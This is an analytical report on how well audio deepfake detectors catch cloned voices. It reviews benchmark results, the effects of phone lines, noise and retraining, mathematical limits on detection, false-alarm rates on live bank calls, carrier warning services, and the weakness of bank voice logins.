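A bank that installs a detector can't control which synthesiser criminals will use or how noisy the phone line will be, so tests on unfamiliar material are the best evidence of whether detection can keep up with voice cloning. Several widely used open detectors do little better than guessing on recent clones, while the best commercial systems now make very few errors on some collections of them.

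### Early warnings from public recordings

In *Does Audio Deepfake Detection Generalize?*, Müller, Czempin and colleagues (2022) rebuilt twelve published detectors and trained them all on speech from ASVspoof 2019. They tested the detectors on In-the-Wild, a new collection of 37.9 hours of real and fake speech by 58 politicians and celebrities. The fakes came from online clips openly presented as fakes, such as Donald Trump reading *Star Wars*. The researchers matched them with real recordings of the same people speaking in a similar style.

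The lowest EER was 1.2% on the contest's own test and 33.9% on In-the-Wild. Retraining the best In-the-Wild detector on all the ASVspoof 2019 speech, including the test clips, only lowered its EER to 33.1%.

*Deepfake-Eval-2024* (Chandra, Lee and colleagues, 2025) contains 56.5 hours of audio in 42 languages, much of it from social media, that people flagged as possibly fake during 2024. Users often submitted clips because they could not tell whether they were real, so the collection is probably harder to classify than a random sample of fakes.

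Three open detectors with AUCs of 0.99 or 1.00 on ASVspoof 2019 scored 0.43, 0.53 and 0.58 on these clips. The average fall of 48% left them close to random guessing, which gives an AUC of 0.5.

Chandra and colleagues also tested eight commercial audio detectors but did not identify their makers in the results. The best one classified 89% of the recordings correctly, with an AUC of 0.93. It missed 16% of the fakes and, judging by the published figures, flagged about 7% of the real recordings as fake.

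Even these results may overstate how well detectors work. When the labelling team could not trace an audio clip to its source, they labelled it fake only if at least two commercial detectors had flagged it and something else about it seemed wrong. The test could therefore leave out clones that fool most commercial detectors.

The researchers then retrained the open detectors on 60% of the collection and tested them on the rest. Their AUCs rose to between 0.88 and 0.92, close to the best commercial result. Outdated training data had evidently caused most of the failure. But both parts of the collection came from the same year and the same websites, so the retrained detectors had probably been trained on speech from many of the synthesisers used in the test.

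### New speakers and new synthesisers

A detector may fail on a new clip because it has never met the speaker or because it has never met the synthesiser. Hong, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *TWINSHIFT*, separated the two. They trained four detectors on clones made with F5-TTS, then changed the speakers, the synthesiser or both. The average EERs were:

| | Familiar speakers | New speakers |
|---|---|---|
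| Familiar synthesiser (F5-TTS) | 1.0% | 5.2% |
| New synthesiser (HierSpeech++) | 39.6% | 54.8% |

Changing the synthesiser hurt detection far more than changing the speakers, probably because a detector trained only on F5-TTS learns that system's traces and may classify speech without them as human. An EER above 50% means that the detector tended to score real speech as more suspicious than synthetic speech.

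In a larger experiment, *TWINSHIFT* paired each of six synthesisers with its own set of real recordings, trained detectors on one pair and tested them on the others. Detectors trained on MeloTTS had EERs below 8% on two of the other synthesisers and between 33% and 84% on the remaining three. This result is harder to interpret because the two easy pairs took their real speech from the same collections as the MeloTTS pair, while the three hard ones used different collections. The detectors may have learned to recognise the recordings as much as the synthesiser.

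All four detectors were older designs without a large pre-trained speech model. Each was trained on speech from only one synthesiser at a time, whereas a serious commercial product would train on dozens. *TWINSHIFT* is therefore better evidence of why detectors fail than of how often a good one would fail.

Two tests published in January 2026 used stronger detectors. Singh and colleagues generated 12,000 clips of everyday dialogue with three recent text-to-speech systems and ran them through three open detectors, all built on large pre-trained models. The EERs were:

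| Detector | Dia2 | Maya1 | MeloTTS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whisper-MesoNet | 27.2% | 36.0% | 17.1% |
| XLS-R-SLS | 7.1% | 17.6% | 27.1% |
| SSL-AASIST | 9.2% | 19.6% | 23.3% |

The detector that did worst on Dia2 and Maya1 did best on MeloTTS, so the ranking of the three detectors depends on the speech generator. Error rates are also worse in practice than the EERs. With the threshold strict enough to let through only 1% of the synthetic clips, the detectors would have flagged between 16% and 85% of the real ones as synthetic.

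A detector sold by UncovAI, Singh and colleagues' company, did much better. Its F1 score, which combines the share of fakes caught with the share of alerts that are correct, was at least 0.985 out of 1 on all three systems. UncovAI chose the synthesisers and the competing detectors, so the result needs independent confirmation.

In the other January test, Hong and colleagues, whose Mandarin clones had passed a speaker verification system, trained a detector on clones from three synthesisers. Its EER was 0.83% on new speakers cloned with the same three, and 24.84% on speech from eight newer systems. The second figure comes from only 326 clips, so the true rate could easily be five percentage points higher or lower, but sampling error can't explain a gap this large.

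The same detector had EERs of only 3.5% and 4.6% on two English tests from ASVspoof 2021, although the language was new to it and so were the synthesisers, which were several years older. Unfamiliar synthesisers are apparently not always hard to detect, and the recent ones were the main difficulty.

### Where the gap has narrowed

The best detectors make few errors on In-the-Wild. *Teffic-Audio*, which did not use that collection for training, has an EER of 1.3%, and a commercial detector from Hiya has 0.7%. Better training data explains much of the improvement. The published version of AASIST has an EER of 43.0%, but *Teffic-Audio* retrained the same small network on its own mix of speech and reduced the figure to 2.2%.

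In-the-Wild contains fakes from 2022 or earlier, while Teffic-Audio was trained on collections published as late as 2025. The result shows that a 2026 detector can catch old fakes from a source it has not seen. That is an advance on 2022, but it doesn't show how well the detector will do on next year's synthesisers.

*Speech DF Arena* (Dowerah, Kulkarni and colleagues, 2025), which introduced a leaderboard of detectors, reported high error rates on speech from outside a detector's training domain. Four systems on the leaderboard now have pooled equal error rates below 2.5% across its 14 tests, but most of those tests are several years old.

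A leaderboard run by the company Podonos uses newer clones. Selvarajan, Verma and Singh (2026), in *Neural Defend Ranks #1 in Global Audio Deepfake Detection Benchmark*, describe its test of 4,524 short English clips, half of them real. The synthetic half comes from about 25 systems, including ElevenLabs, F5-TTS and Chatterbox. Podonos keeps the labels and the full list of synthesisers private, and scores each detector at its normal threshold. The lowest error rate fell sharply within six months:

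| Release in 2026 | Systems tested | Systems at least 95% accurate | Lowest error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| May | 8 | 2 | 1.95% |
| June | 16 | 4 | 1.95% |
| August | 18 | 6 | 0.53% |
| September | 23 | 8 | 0.44% |
| October | 28 | 13 | 0.07% |

The October winners were two versions of ARCAS, Selvarajan and colleagues' own product. Each made three errors in the whole test. Other commercial products varied enormously:

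| Detector | Synthetic clips missed | Real clips flagged | Clips declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARCAS 290M | 0.0% | 0.1% | 0% |
| Resemble DETECT-World | 0.4% | 0.7% | 0% |
| Hiya | 1.2% | 0.5% | 2.3% |
| Pindrop | 3.7% | 6.2% | 0% |
| Corsound AI | 23.1% | 1.0% | 14.3% |
| Hive | 30.5% | 2.4% | 0% |
| Reality Defender | 3.6% | 53.7% | 17.2% |

Nine of the eleven open detectors, which anyone can download, were only 48% to 63% accurate, where guessing would give 50%. Someone who tries a free detector and someone who buys the best commercial one could therefore reach opposite conclusions about whether detection works.

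Podonos' *Audio Deepfake Detection Benchmark* does not compare vendors on entirely equal terms. Entrants run their own detectors on the published clips and email in the results. Since October, vendors have seen their scores before deciding whether to publish them, which tends to keep poor results off the list. Podonos itself ran only three of the commercial systems, and two of them, Hive and Reality Defender, took the last two places among the commercial entries.

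The false-alarm rates may also be too low. All the real clips come from three public collections of read speech that researchers have used for years, so a detector may have trained on the same recordings or very similar ones.

DFBench, another leaderboard with test clips that developers cannot train on, shows less dramatic results. Its top system, from Resemble AI, correctly identified 98.9% of the fakes but wrongly flagged 5.6% of the real recordings.

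Podonos has kept its test fixed since May, and one Resemble detector scored exactly 98.05% in May, June and October. The error rate has therefore fallen because detectors have improved, but also because speech from the test's synthesisers has had more time to enter their training data. Podonos acknowledges that it will have to change the collection as new synthesisers appear.

So the gap has closed on In-the-Wild and, for the best commercial systems, nearly closed on the Podonos clips. The evidence that it has closed is much weaker for synthesisers released after a detector was finished. The January tests come closest to testing this, but they mostly used open detectors. Nobody appears to have published a better test, which would freeze the strongest detectors and their thresholds on a given day and then try them only on synthesisers released later.

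### Phone lines and calling apps

A telephone call removes much of the sound that detectors rely on. A traditional line carries only frequencies between about 300 and 3,400 hertz, so any traces of synthesis above that range disappear. The line also compresses what remains. *Which Acoustic Features Survive Compression?* (2026) explains that a detector trained on clean recordings learns subtle cues that compression can distort or erase.

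Calling apps process speech even more heavily. They suppress noise, cancel echo, adjust the volume and fill in sound that the network has lost. Xue, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *RTCFake*, measured the combined effect by sending real and synthetic speech through seven apps, including Zoom, WeChat and Telegram, and recording it at the other end. They trained the same detector design on different material:

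| Training material | EER on original files | Average EER after transmission |
|---|---|---|
| ASVspoof 5 | 42.5% | 44.9% |
| CD-ADD, the best of eight public collections | 33.9% | 34.0% |
| The researchers' own original files | 5.4% | 13.8% |
| The same speech after transmission | 9.6% | 8.4% |
| Matched pairs of original and transmitted speech | 4.8% | 6.8% |

Transmission more than doubled the error rate of a detector trained on the researchers' original files. The equal error rate (EER) was 6.8% on Zoom and 20.4% on the Chinese app QQ. Training only on transmitted speech helped with calls but made the detector worse on the original files. The best approach used both versions of each recording and trained the network to represent each speech sound similarly before and after the call.

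Detectors trained on the public collections did poorly even on the original files, which had not been sent through a call. This suggests that unfamiliar synthesisers and recordings were a bigger problem than the calling apps. Correcting for the effects of the line would not fix a detector that had never learned to recognise the clones.

Other work supports training on realistic calls. In *On Deepfake Voice Detection*, Delgado, Ramondetti and colleagues (2025) included the effects of communication channels in their training data. They report that accuracy improved by 39% in laboratory tests and 57% on a real-world benchmark, presumably in relative terms, and conclude that realistic data matter more than a larger model.

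The strongest detectors may already cope well with ordinary compression. According to Selvarajan and colleagues, ARCAS was at least 99.69% accurate in each of the 12 compression and telephone conditions in ASVspoof 5. But the contest organisers simulated those conditions in software, and real calls are also affected by handsets, room acoustics and lost data. Podonos has released versions of its clips that imitate landline, mobile and internet calls. Results for these would be more useful to a bank choosing a detector than results for clean files, but Podonos had published none as of the October release.

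Neural codecs could make it even harder to tell real speech from fake on calls. *Exposing and Mitigating Neural Codec Vulnerabilities in Audio Deepfake Detection* (2026) found that these codecs reduce detectors' accuracy more than conventional compression does. Detectors that had learned to treat codec-processed speech as fake were the least robust, and they wrongly flagged more real speech as fake when it had only been compressed.

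### Background noise

Noise can hide a synthesiser's traces or make a real voice look strange to a detector. When Hong and colleagues added background noise 10 decibels quieter than the speech, the equal error rate (EER) of their detector rose from 0.83% to 16.24%. Training on artificially distorted speech reduced the EER in noise to 2.55% and slightly improved performance on clean speech.

That remedy works best when the noise resembles the training data. The detector that Xue and colleagues trained on matched pairs had an EER of 3.9% on clean speech, but this rose to between 9.3% and 13.4% with noises that were not in its training data, such as rain, typing and a busy office. Chandra and colleagues found that even detectors retrained on their collection were about 8% less accurate on clips with background noise and 18% less accurate on clips with background music.

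Removing noise from a recording before running a detector does not reliably help. Nguyen, Abuadbba and colleagues (2025), in *Can Current Detectors Catch Face-to-Voice Deepfake Attacks?*, found that some detectors did worse on cleaned-up recordings than on noisy ones. They suggest that the cleaning removes fine details the detectors need. Calling apps apply similar processing automatically, so a call that sounds clear to both people can still be hard for a detector to judge.

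### Short clips, other languages and crying voices

Detectors can be less accurate on short clips. Müller and colleagues compared detectors given whole recordings with versions limited to four seconds. On ASVspoof 2019 speech, the average EER was 9.9% with whole recordings and 18.9% with the shorter clips. Better detectors seem to need less audio, because the Podonos clips average only 4.8 seconds. But Reality Defender's product declined every clip shorter than 1.5 seconds, and the crying voice in the call to Deborah Del Mastro spoke only eleven words.

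In the available tests, detectors' performance has dropped less with a change of language than with a change of synthesiser. Hong and colleagues' detector did only slightly worse when it moved from Mandarin to English, probably because its pre-trained model had already been trained on many languages. In Chandra and colleagues' collection, the retrained detectors were about 7% less accurate on speech in languages other than English.

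Teffic-Audio did worst on one track of a Chinese contest but well on another, so language is unlikely to be the reason. Adding varied distortions to the training data roughly halved the error on the difficult track, which suggests that sound quality was the main problem. These results provide limited evidence about languages with little recorded speech, and the Podonos test is entirely in English.

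Emotional speech is the largest gap in the evidence on distress scams. Most detectors were trained on calm speech, often read aloud, while Maya1 can laugh, whisper and sigh on request. Singh and colleagues knew of no systematic study of detectors on emotional synthetic speech. They included Maya1 partly for this reason, but their results don't separate emotional clips from neutral ones. Sobbing could expose more of a synthesiser's flaws, or it could lead a detector to flag a real person in distress as synthetic.

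### What retraining fixes and what it can break

Developers usually respond to a new synthesiser by training their detector on its speech. Nguyen and colleagues tested this approach on an attack that generates a voice from a photograph of the victim's face rather than a voice sample. They retrained four detectors on real speech and about 4,200 of these fakes. They then checked whether the detectors could still recognise fakes from SpeechT5, an ordinary text-to-speech system that was not in the new training data.

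| Detector | EER on face-to-voice fakes before | After retraining | Accuracy on SpeechT5 speech |
|---|---|---|---|
| AASIST | 16.3% | 0.3% | Roughly unchanged |
| Detector designed to find traces shared by many synthesisers | 27.1% | 0.2% | Improved |
| Detector designed to find vocoder traces | 56.6% | 0.4% | Fell from 38.7% to 3.9% |
| TCM | 43.3% | 15.0% | Fell by nearly 10% |

Retraining solved the new problem for three of the four detectors, but two of the four became worse at recognising SpeechT5. The vocoder detector was already poor at this and became almost useless, apparently because it had replaced its old cues with ones specific to the face-to-voice system. The detector that improved on SpeechT5 was designed to separate traces common to many synthesisers from those specific to one.

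The study tested only four detectors and one other synthesiser, too few to show how often retraining backfires. The damage is also partly avoidable, since Teffic-Audio's balanced mix of old and new fakes kept its error rates low on most of the 14 tests. This takes more computing power and a large archive of older fakes, but a company that sells detectors should have both.

Retraining also takes time. A developer can generate thousands of training clips soon after the release of a new synthesiser with open weights. If criminals use a private or modified system, the developer must first obtain recordings of its speech, which victims rarely have. The developer must then check the updated detector for new weaknesses and persuade customers to install it. Hong and colleagues estimate that new kinds of synthesiser appear every month while retraining takes months or years, though they give no data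 for either figure.

Until the update arrives, no installed copy of the detector has been trained on the new synthesiser's speech. Criminals can raise the miss rate further by disguising their clones.

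## Mathematical limits and false alarms on live calls

Retraining teaches a detector to find the traces of a new synthesiser only if the synthesiser leaves any. If synthetic speech became statistically identical to real speech, no detector could tell them apart. When the two are similar but not identical, there is a mathematical limit on how low a detector's error can go. Live calls pose another problem, regardless of how realistic clones are. Clones are probably so rare that most of the calls flagged by even a very accurate detector would be from genuine callers.

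### The best possible detector

Even a detector given the exact rates at which people and synthesisers produce every possible clip can make mistakes. If half of all clips are synthetic, its best strategy is to attribute each clip to the source that produces it more often, but this is wrong whenever the clip came from the other source.

Suppose, for example, that there are only four kinds of clip:

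| Kind of clip | Share of real speech | Share of synthetic speech | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40% | 25% | 15 points |
| B | 30% | 25% | 5 points |
| C | 20% | 25% | 5 points |
| D | 10% | 25% | 15 points |

The total variation distance (TV) measures how far apart real and synthetic speech are. It is half the sum of the absolute differences between their shares of each kind of clip, here 20 percentage points, or 0.2. It also equals the largest difference between their shares of any group of clips. Here that group is kinds C and D, which together make up 50% of synthetic speech but only 30% of real speech. TV ranges from 0, when the two sources are identical, to 1, when they never produce the same clip.

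The ideal detector labels kinds A and B real and kinds C and D synthetic. It is right about 70% of the real clips and 50% of the synthetic ones, which averages 60%. This follows a standard rule, which Schnell (2026), in *Who Wrote This?*, explains for AI-written text:

best accuracy = (1 + TV) / 2

Sadasivan, Kumar and colleagues (2023), in *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?*, proved a similar limit for the AUC:

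AUC ≤ 1/2 + TV − TV²/2

With a total variation distance (TV) of 0.2, a detector's AUC can't exceed 0.68. Both formulas apply to any two sources, so they hold for speech as well as text.

A third version is more useful to a bank because it limits the two kinds of error directly. At any threshold, the miss rate and the false-alarm rate add up to at least 1 − TV. At a TV of 0.2, a detector that flags only 1% of real speech can catch at most 21% of clones. Catching 90% of clones at the same false-alarm rate requires a TV of at least 0.89.

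### Why a phone line cannot help

Phone compression cannot raise the total variation distance (TV) between real and synthetic clips, which measures how well an ideal detector can tell them apart. An ideal detector given the original clips could compress them itself, so it would do at least as well as one that received only the compressed versions.

But compression can easily lower the TV. If a phone line made kinds A and D sound the same, the merged group would contain 50% of real speech and 50% of synthetic speech, so it would give no evidence of a clip's source. The TV would fall from 0.2 to 0.05, and the best possible accuracy from 60% to 52.5%.

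An actual detector can still do better on compressed speech than on the originals. Xue and colleagues found this with a detector they had trained only on transmitted calls. It was far from ideal, and it did best on the kind of audio it had been trained on.

The South Korean carrier LG Uplus says its phone-based detector looks for abnormal high frequencies created during synthesis, according to Asia Business Daily's *Free AI Phishing Blocker*. Traditional phone lines remove these frequencies, and even high-definition mobile calls keep only frequencies up to about 7,000 hertz. A detector on the receiving phone cannot recover any trace of synthesis that the line has removed.

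### More speech and more clues

Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues (2023) replied in *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection* that the limit looks too pessimistic if applied to a single short sample. As long as the two sources differ at all, more independent samples make them easier to distinguish, and the total variation (TV) distance between the sources, measured over the whole collection, approaches 1.

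Suppose that a faint acoustic clue appears in 60% of synthetic segments and 40% of real ones. One segment has a TV of 0.2. With several independent segments, the best strategy is to go with the majority:

| Independent segments | Best possible accuracy | TV of the whole set |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 0.20 |
| 5 | 68% | 0.37 |
| 25 | 85% | 0.69 |
| 101 | 98% | 0.96 |

A detector needs more speech when each segment provides a weaker clue. According to Chakraborty and colleagues' formula, halving the total variation (TV) distance between real and synthetic segments roughly quadruples the number of segments needed.

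A hundred seconds of one phone call are not a hundred independent samples, because they share a speaker, a microphone and a line. If a genuine caller has an unusually flat voice, it will probably sound flat throughout. Schnell notes that extra evidence can't make an ideal detector worse, but it need not bring the error close to zero. Chakraborty and colleagues' main example was a social media account with many posts, and a fraudster's call may contain far less material.

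Other kinds of evidence may therefore help more than more audio of the same voice. The phone number, the caller's request and the history of the account can all separate fraudulent calls from genuine ones, even if the audio cannot. The person judging a call can also ask another question, which Schnell points out is impossible with a finished essay.

### What the limit says about today's synthesisers

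Nobody appears to have measured the total variation distance (TV) for speech, so we can't conclude from the formulas that today's clones are undetectable. Even for text, Sadasivan and colleagues describe estimating the true value as extremely challenging. They therefore simplified the problem by sorting GPT-2's vocabulary into five groups and comparing sequences of groups instead of words. Larger versions of the model came closer to human writing. This is indirect evidence, from old text models, that better imitators are harder to detect.

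Detector tests give some evidence of how much cloned speech differs from real speech, because a detector can score well only if the total variation distance (TV) between the two is high. ARCAS's nearly perfect score on the Podonos clips implies a TV above 0.99 for that collection, though some of the separation may come from differences in recording. Even so, the result is hard to reconcile with the claim that current clones are already indistinguishable from real voices.

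A detector's poor result doesn't show that the total variation distance (TV) is low. In the test by Singh and colleagues, one open detector had about twice the error rate of another on the same speech from Maya1, so the weaker one evidently missed information in the clips.

Real and synthetic speech also have no single TV. Schnell makes this point about writing, where students, novelists and lawyers differ and AI models keep changing. Similarly, a value measured on audiobook readers may not apply to tired bank customers on a poor line, and a new synthesiser can change it suddenly. Developers can deliberately raise the TV by adding a watermark, but this helps only with speech from systems that use one.

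### One clone in 100,000 calls

Suppose a bank receives 10 million calls, 100 of which use cloned voices. Its detector misses 1% of cloned voices and wrongly flags 1% of genuine ones. It catches 99 of the 100 cloned calls but also flags about 100,000 genuine calls, so only about one alert in 1,000 is correct.

The detector works equally well on every call, but genuine callers far outnumber clones. If the bank's staff spent two minutes checking each flagged caller, they would spend more than 3,300 hours on false alarms.

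The bank could instead run the detector only on calls that request a payment. If there are 100,000 of these and they include all 100 clones, one request in 1,000 is cloned. The detector still catches 99 clones but now flags only 999 genuine callers, so about 9% of its alerts are right. The bank could also choose a stricter threshold, which the table assumes would miss 20% of clones and flag 0.01% of genuine callers:

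| Calls checked | Threshold | Clones caught | Genuine callers flagged | Alerts that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 10 million | Normal | 99 | 99,999 | 0.1% |
| All 10 million | Strict | 80 | 1,000 | 7.4% |
| 100,000 payment requests | Normal | 99 | 999 | 9.0% |
| 100,000 payment requests | Strict | 80 | 10 | 89% |

If a bank checks only payment requests, a criminal could use one call to change the phone number on an account and move the money later by another route. The bank would need to check requests for such changes too.

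The figure of 100 clones is only an illustration. Layton, Tucker and colleagues, in *SoK*, found no study that measured how common synthetic media are. They calculated that, in a typical call centre, only one in 333 alerts from what was then widely seen as the best detector would be correct. By contrast, about 88% of the clips in the speech collections that researchers use to test detectors are synthetic. For video, *The DeepFake Detection Challenge (DFDC) Dataset* (2020) had warned that fakes might make up less than one video in a million, so false alarms would outnumber correct ones even for an extremely accurate detector.

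For half of the alerts on all 10 million calls to be right, the false-alarm rate would have to be about one in 100,000. The best detector on the Podonos clips had a rate of about 0.1%, a hundred times too high. Current benchmarks are also too small to test such a low rate. To show with 95% confidence that false alarms occur less than once in 100,000 calls, a tester would need about 300,000 genuine calls with no false alarms, and the Podonos test has only 2,262 real clips.

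Accuracy is also an almost meaningless measure when clones are rare. One open detector in the June edition of the Podonos test flagged 0.5% of real clips but missed 97.5% of synthetic ones. Half of the clips were synthetic, so its accuracy was 51%. On the imaginary bank's line, it would be 99.5% accurate while missing nearly every clone.

### How a weak alert can still help

Alerts narrow the search even when nearly all of them are wrong. In the example with 10 million calls, the 1% of calls that the detector flags include 99 of the 100 clones. Whether that is useful depends on what the bank does next. Freezing 100,000 customers' accounts would be unacceptable, but asking those customers for a quick confirmation in the bank's app might be tolerable.

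An alert is also more useful when combined with other signs of fraud. Before the bank knows anything else about a payment request, the odds that the caller is a clone are 1 to 999. Each sign multiplies those odds by how many times as often it appears in cloned calls as in genuine ones.

Suppose that two signs, a payment to a new recipient and a call from an unfamiliar phone, are each ten times as common in cloned calls as in genuine ones. The odds that a call with both signs is cloned are 100 to 999, or a 9% chance. A poor detector might catch 80% of clones and wrongly flag 10% of genuine callers. If it flags the call, the odds are multiplied by eight and the chance rises to about 44%. If it does not flag the call, the chance falls to about 2%.

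This calculation assumes that the signs are independent. A customer who has just bought a new phone may call from an unfamiliar device and also sound unfamiliar to the detector. The calculation would then overstate the danger. A bank would have to measure how often the two signs occur together among its own customers.

Ho, Khushu and Raza (2026), in *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes*, suggest also looking for signs of fraud in the conversation. In their invented example, a supposed chief executive orders an urgent transfer, asks for secrecy, bypasses the normal approval process and refuses to let the employee check with the finance chief. Each of these could be innocent, but together they are suspicious. Such signs would also expose a human impostor. Ho and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has yet established how reliably these signs distinguish fraud from legitimate calls.

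A detector can correctly identify synthetic speech and still raise a false alarm about fraud. For example, someone who has lost their speech may call the bank using a synthetic version of their own voice. The bank would be wrong to treat that customer as a criminal because of the alert.

### Detectors in call centres

Evidence from laboratory tests is now plentiful, but operators of live systems publish very little about their errors. The most useful independent figures for call centres still come from recorded clips. Pindrop, whose products screen calls to banks and other companies, had a false-alarm rate of 6.2% in the Podonos test. At that rate, its detector would flag about 620,000 of the imaginary bank's callers. Pindrop's customers can presumably change the threshold and combine the score with other evidence, so the number of callers they actually challenge may differ.

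Selvarajan and colleagues argue that a contact centre lets fraud through if its detector misses many fakes and blocks genuine customers if it raises many false alarms, and that their own product avoids both problems. But their evidence is the Podonos test, which can't show how many of the product's alerts would be correct on a real customer line.

Detectors must also be fast enough to give a warning before the money is transferred. In June, Pindrop's detector took an average of 0.28 seconds to analyze a Podonos clip, Resemble AI's took about 1.2 seconds, and Reality Defender's took 5.7 seconds. Reality Defender's time was longer than the average clip, so it could not have kept up with a live conversation under those conditions.

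South Korea's National Health Insurance Service began using a voice authentication system from the carrier KT at its call centre in May 2024. Financial News' *Detecting Altered Voices with AI* (2025) reports that KT considers its synthetic-voice detection already verified through that system. The article gives no miss rate or false-alarm rate for the call centre.

### Warnings on the phone

South Korea also has the most extensive public record of phone-based warnings. In February 2026 its science ministry urged people to use services from Samsung and the three main mobile carriers, all of which analyse calls on the handset. According to Asia Business Daily's *Voice Phishing Surging Over Lunar New Year, Detected in Real Time*, the Samsung and SK Telecom services analysed what the caller said, while those from KT and LG Uplus also checked whether the voice was synthetic and compared it with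 recordings of known criminals.

KT's first version, launched in January 2025, analysed only the conversation. The company reported 90.3% "detection accuracy" among 1,528 calls that had triggered an alert and that it could verify. This seems to be the share of verified alerts that were correct, which would mean about 150 were wrong. It doesn't show how many scams the software missed or how many alerts KT could not verify. KT admitted that ordinary calls about bills and payments had triggered false alarms, but Commsrisk's *False Positives for Voice Phishing AI on Korean Phones* pointed out that the company gave no rate.

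KT later announced 91.6% accuracy for the first half of 2025, when the service analysed 14.6 million calls. KT was probably again counting only checked alerts. If the figure instead meant that 8.4% of genuine calls triggered a warning, users would have received about 1.2 million false alarms. The figure does not cover cloned-voice detection, because KT did not add that feature until 30 July.

LG Uplus launched its synthetic-voice detector, Anti-DeepVoice, on 30 June 2025. The company trained it on 3,000 hours of calls and advertised a verdict within five seconds, according to Asia Business Daily's *Catching Voice Phishing in Just 5 Seconds... LG Uplus Commercializes 'Anti-DeepVoice'*. *Real-time On-device Vishing Detection and Anti-DeepVoice Protection* (2025), a case study by the mobile industry's trade association, GSMA, reports 95% accuracy and about 5,500 detections a month. It does not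 separate synthetic-voice alerts from conversation alerts in the accuracy figure and gives no false-alarm rate.

The 95% almost certainly doesn't mean that 5% of genuine calls set off an alert. At that rate, 10,000 users who each made only 11 calls in a month, or 110,000 calls in total, would set off 5,500 false alarms.

A second case study, GSMA's *LG Uplus*, says that the company detected more than 5,500 manipulated voices in the month after launch and that the technology prevented an estimated 290 billion won (roughly $200 million) in losses. That is about 53 million won for each flagged call, so the estimate apparently counts nearly every alert as a fraud that would otherwise have succeeded. The total is also almost half of the 642 billion won South Koreans lost to all voice phishing in the first half of 2025. Without knowing how many of the flagged callers were criminals, outsiders can't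 tell how much money the warnings saved.

All of these service figures come from the companies. None of the reports gives the number of people who hung up after a warning, although Ho and colleagues argue that detectors should be judged by how many frauds they prevent and how many legitimate conversations they leave uninterrupted. False alarms may also become more harmful. KT has agreed to share its alerts with banks, which could then monitor an account or block a withdrawal. Combining the carrier's evidence with the bank's could make alerts more reliable, but a mistaken alert could stop a customer's payment.

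### Checking the phone instead of the voice

Google introduced a different kind of warning for Android phones in June 2026. When someone calls from a number in the user's contacts, the caller's phone silently confirms that the call comes from that device. If a criminal has faked the number, the confirmation will be missing, according to eWeek's *Google Rolls Out Android Fake Call Detection to Fight AI Voice Scams*.

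This check doesn't analyze the voice, so it works however good the clone is and would work equally well against a human mimic. Its main limitation is that both people need Android phones with Google's phone, messaging and contacts apps, according to 9to5Google. It also can't verify a stranger, such as the man who told Deborah Del Mastro that he had kidnapped her daughter.

Bell Canada added AI-based detection of faked numbers to its mobile network in July 2026. The service works on Android phones and iPhones and starts automatically, according to Telecompaper's *Bell launches AI-powered spoofed call detection service*. It too can catch some impostors without analysing their voices.

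Detection of synthetic speech inside the phone network is at an earlier stage. Telecompaper's *Ribbon brings out network-level Call Trust Deepfake Detection* reports that Ribbon Communications, which makes telephone network equipment, has announced a product for carriers, companies and government agencies. Customers are due to begin laboratory trials in early 2027. The low base rate will be an even greater problem on a carrier's network than at a bank, because the detector will screen all kinds of calls, not just requests for money. If a carrier screened 100 million calls a day with a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, it would wrongly flag about 100,000 of them.

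## Voice authentication at banks and what can replace it

Criminals can use a cloned voice against a bank's customers in two ways. In an account takeover, the caller deceives the bank by posing as a customer. In authorised push payment fraud, the caller poses as someone else, such as a relative or the bank itself, and persuades the real customer to make the transfer. Checking the customer's identity can stop an account takeover but not push payment fraud, where the real customer instructs the bank.

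In Britain, push payment fraud costs far more than remote banking fraud, in which criminals get into an account by telephone, internet or app. According to the banks' trade association, UK Finance (2026), losses to push payment fraud rose by 19% to £576.4 million in 2025. Losses to remote banking fraud fell by 27% to £104.4 million, although cases rose by 11%. Neither total shows how many of the criminals used cloned voices.

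### How a voice login works

Voice logins use speaker verification, which compares a caller's voice with a stored description of the customer's voice that banks call a voiceprint. Lloyds Bank's *Voice ID* describes a typical system. To enrol, the customer phones the bank, proves their identity in the usual way, agrees to a recording and says "My voice is my password" at least three times. On later calls, the customer enters their account details and says the phrase again. Some systems need no phrase. Ulster Bank's *Voice ID*, for example, recognises customers while they talk to staff.

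The caller passes if the match score reaches the bank's threshold. Under the *Digital Identity Guidelines* (2025) from NIST, the US standards agency, permitted biometric checks should accept no more than one impostor in 10,000 and reject fewer than 5% of genuine users. At a 5% rejection rate, a bank with a million genuine voice logins a year would reject 50,000 of them. It therefore needs another way to let those customers in, and the account is only as safe as the weaker of the two routes. Lloyds uses security questions, or a security number or password if the customer has one.

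Customers can replace a stolen password, but they can't change their voice, and anyone who has given a talk or posted a video has already made theirs public. HMRC, the British tax authority, lets callers delete a voiceprint and record another, according to its *Voice Biometrics Project* (2025), but the new one still describes the same voice. The phrase callers speak adds no secrecy, because HMRC and Lloyds use the same one and both publish it. A good clone might therefore work at both, a risk customers can avoid with passwords by choosing a different one for each.

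### Tests of voice logins

In 2023, reporters from The Wall Street Journal and Vice fooled their own banks' voice checks with synthetic speech, according to Biometric Update's *6 US banks buttonholed on voice biometrics*. Sherrod Brown, who then chaired the Senate Banking Committee, wrote to six large financial companies to ask what they were doing about the problem. The reporters showed that the attack was possible, but not how often it would work, because failed attempts would have been less likely to be published.

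In a January 2026 study by Hong and colleagues, a voice verification system accepted between 43% and 83% of clones. The clones' average similarity to the real speaker ranged from 0.56 to 0.68. According to the study, two real recordings of the same person typically score between 0.6 and 0.8. Because the ranges overlap, a threshold high enough to exclude most clones would also reject many customers.

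The researchers tested a system they had trained themselves on a public collection of speech, although the paper's abstract refers to commercial systems. A bank may also check the caller's phone and number, or run a synthetic speech detector. The results therefore don't show how often a cloned voice would get into an account at any particular bank.

A voice match proves little if the caller could be using a clone. Suppose genuine customers pass 95% of the time and random human impostors pass once in 10,000 attempts. A customer's chance of passing is then 9,500 times that of a human impostor, but only 1.1 to 2.2 times that of the clones in this study.

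### Who still relies on the voice

NIST's guidelines allow US government agencies to use a face or fingerprint as part of a login, but only together with a physical device such as a phone. The guidelines prohibit voice comparison. Private banks do not have to follow this rule.

Other governments are still enrolling voices. HMRC introduced voice login on its main income tax line in July 2025 and scheduled it for four more lines by the end of November. Callers who enrol no longer have to answer security questions. The Australian Taxation Office's *Privacy notice* (2026) describes a similar system, and New Zealand's Inland Revenue requires a voiceprint for some self-service options, according to its *Verifying your identity*.

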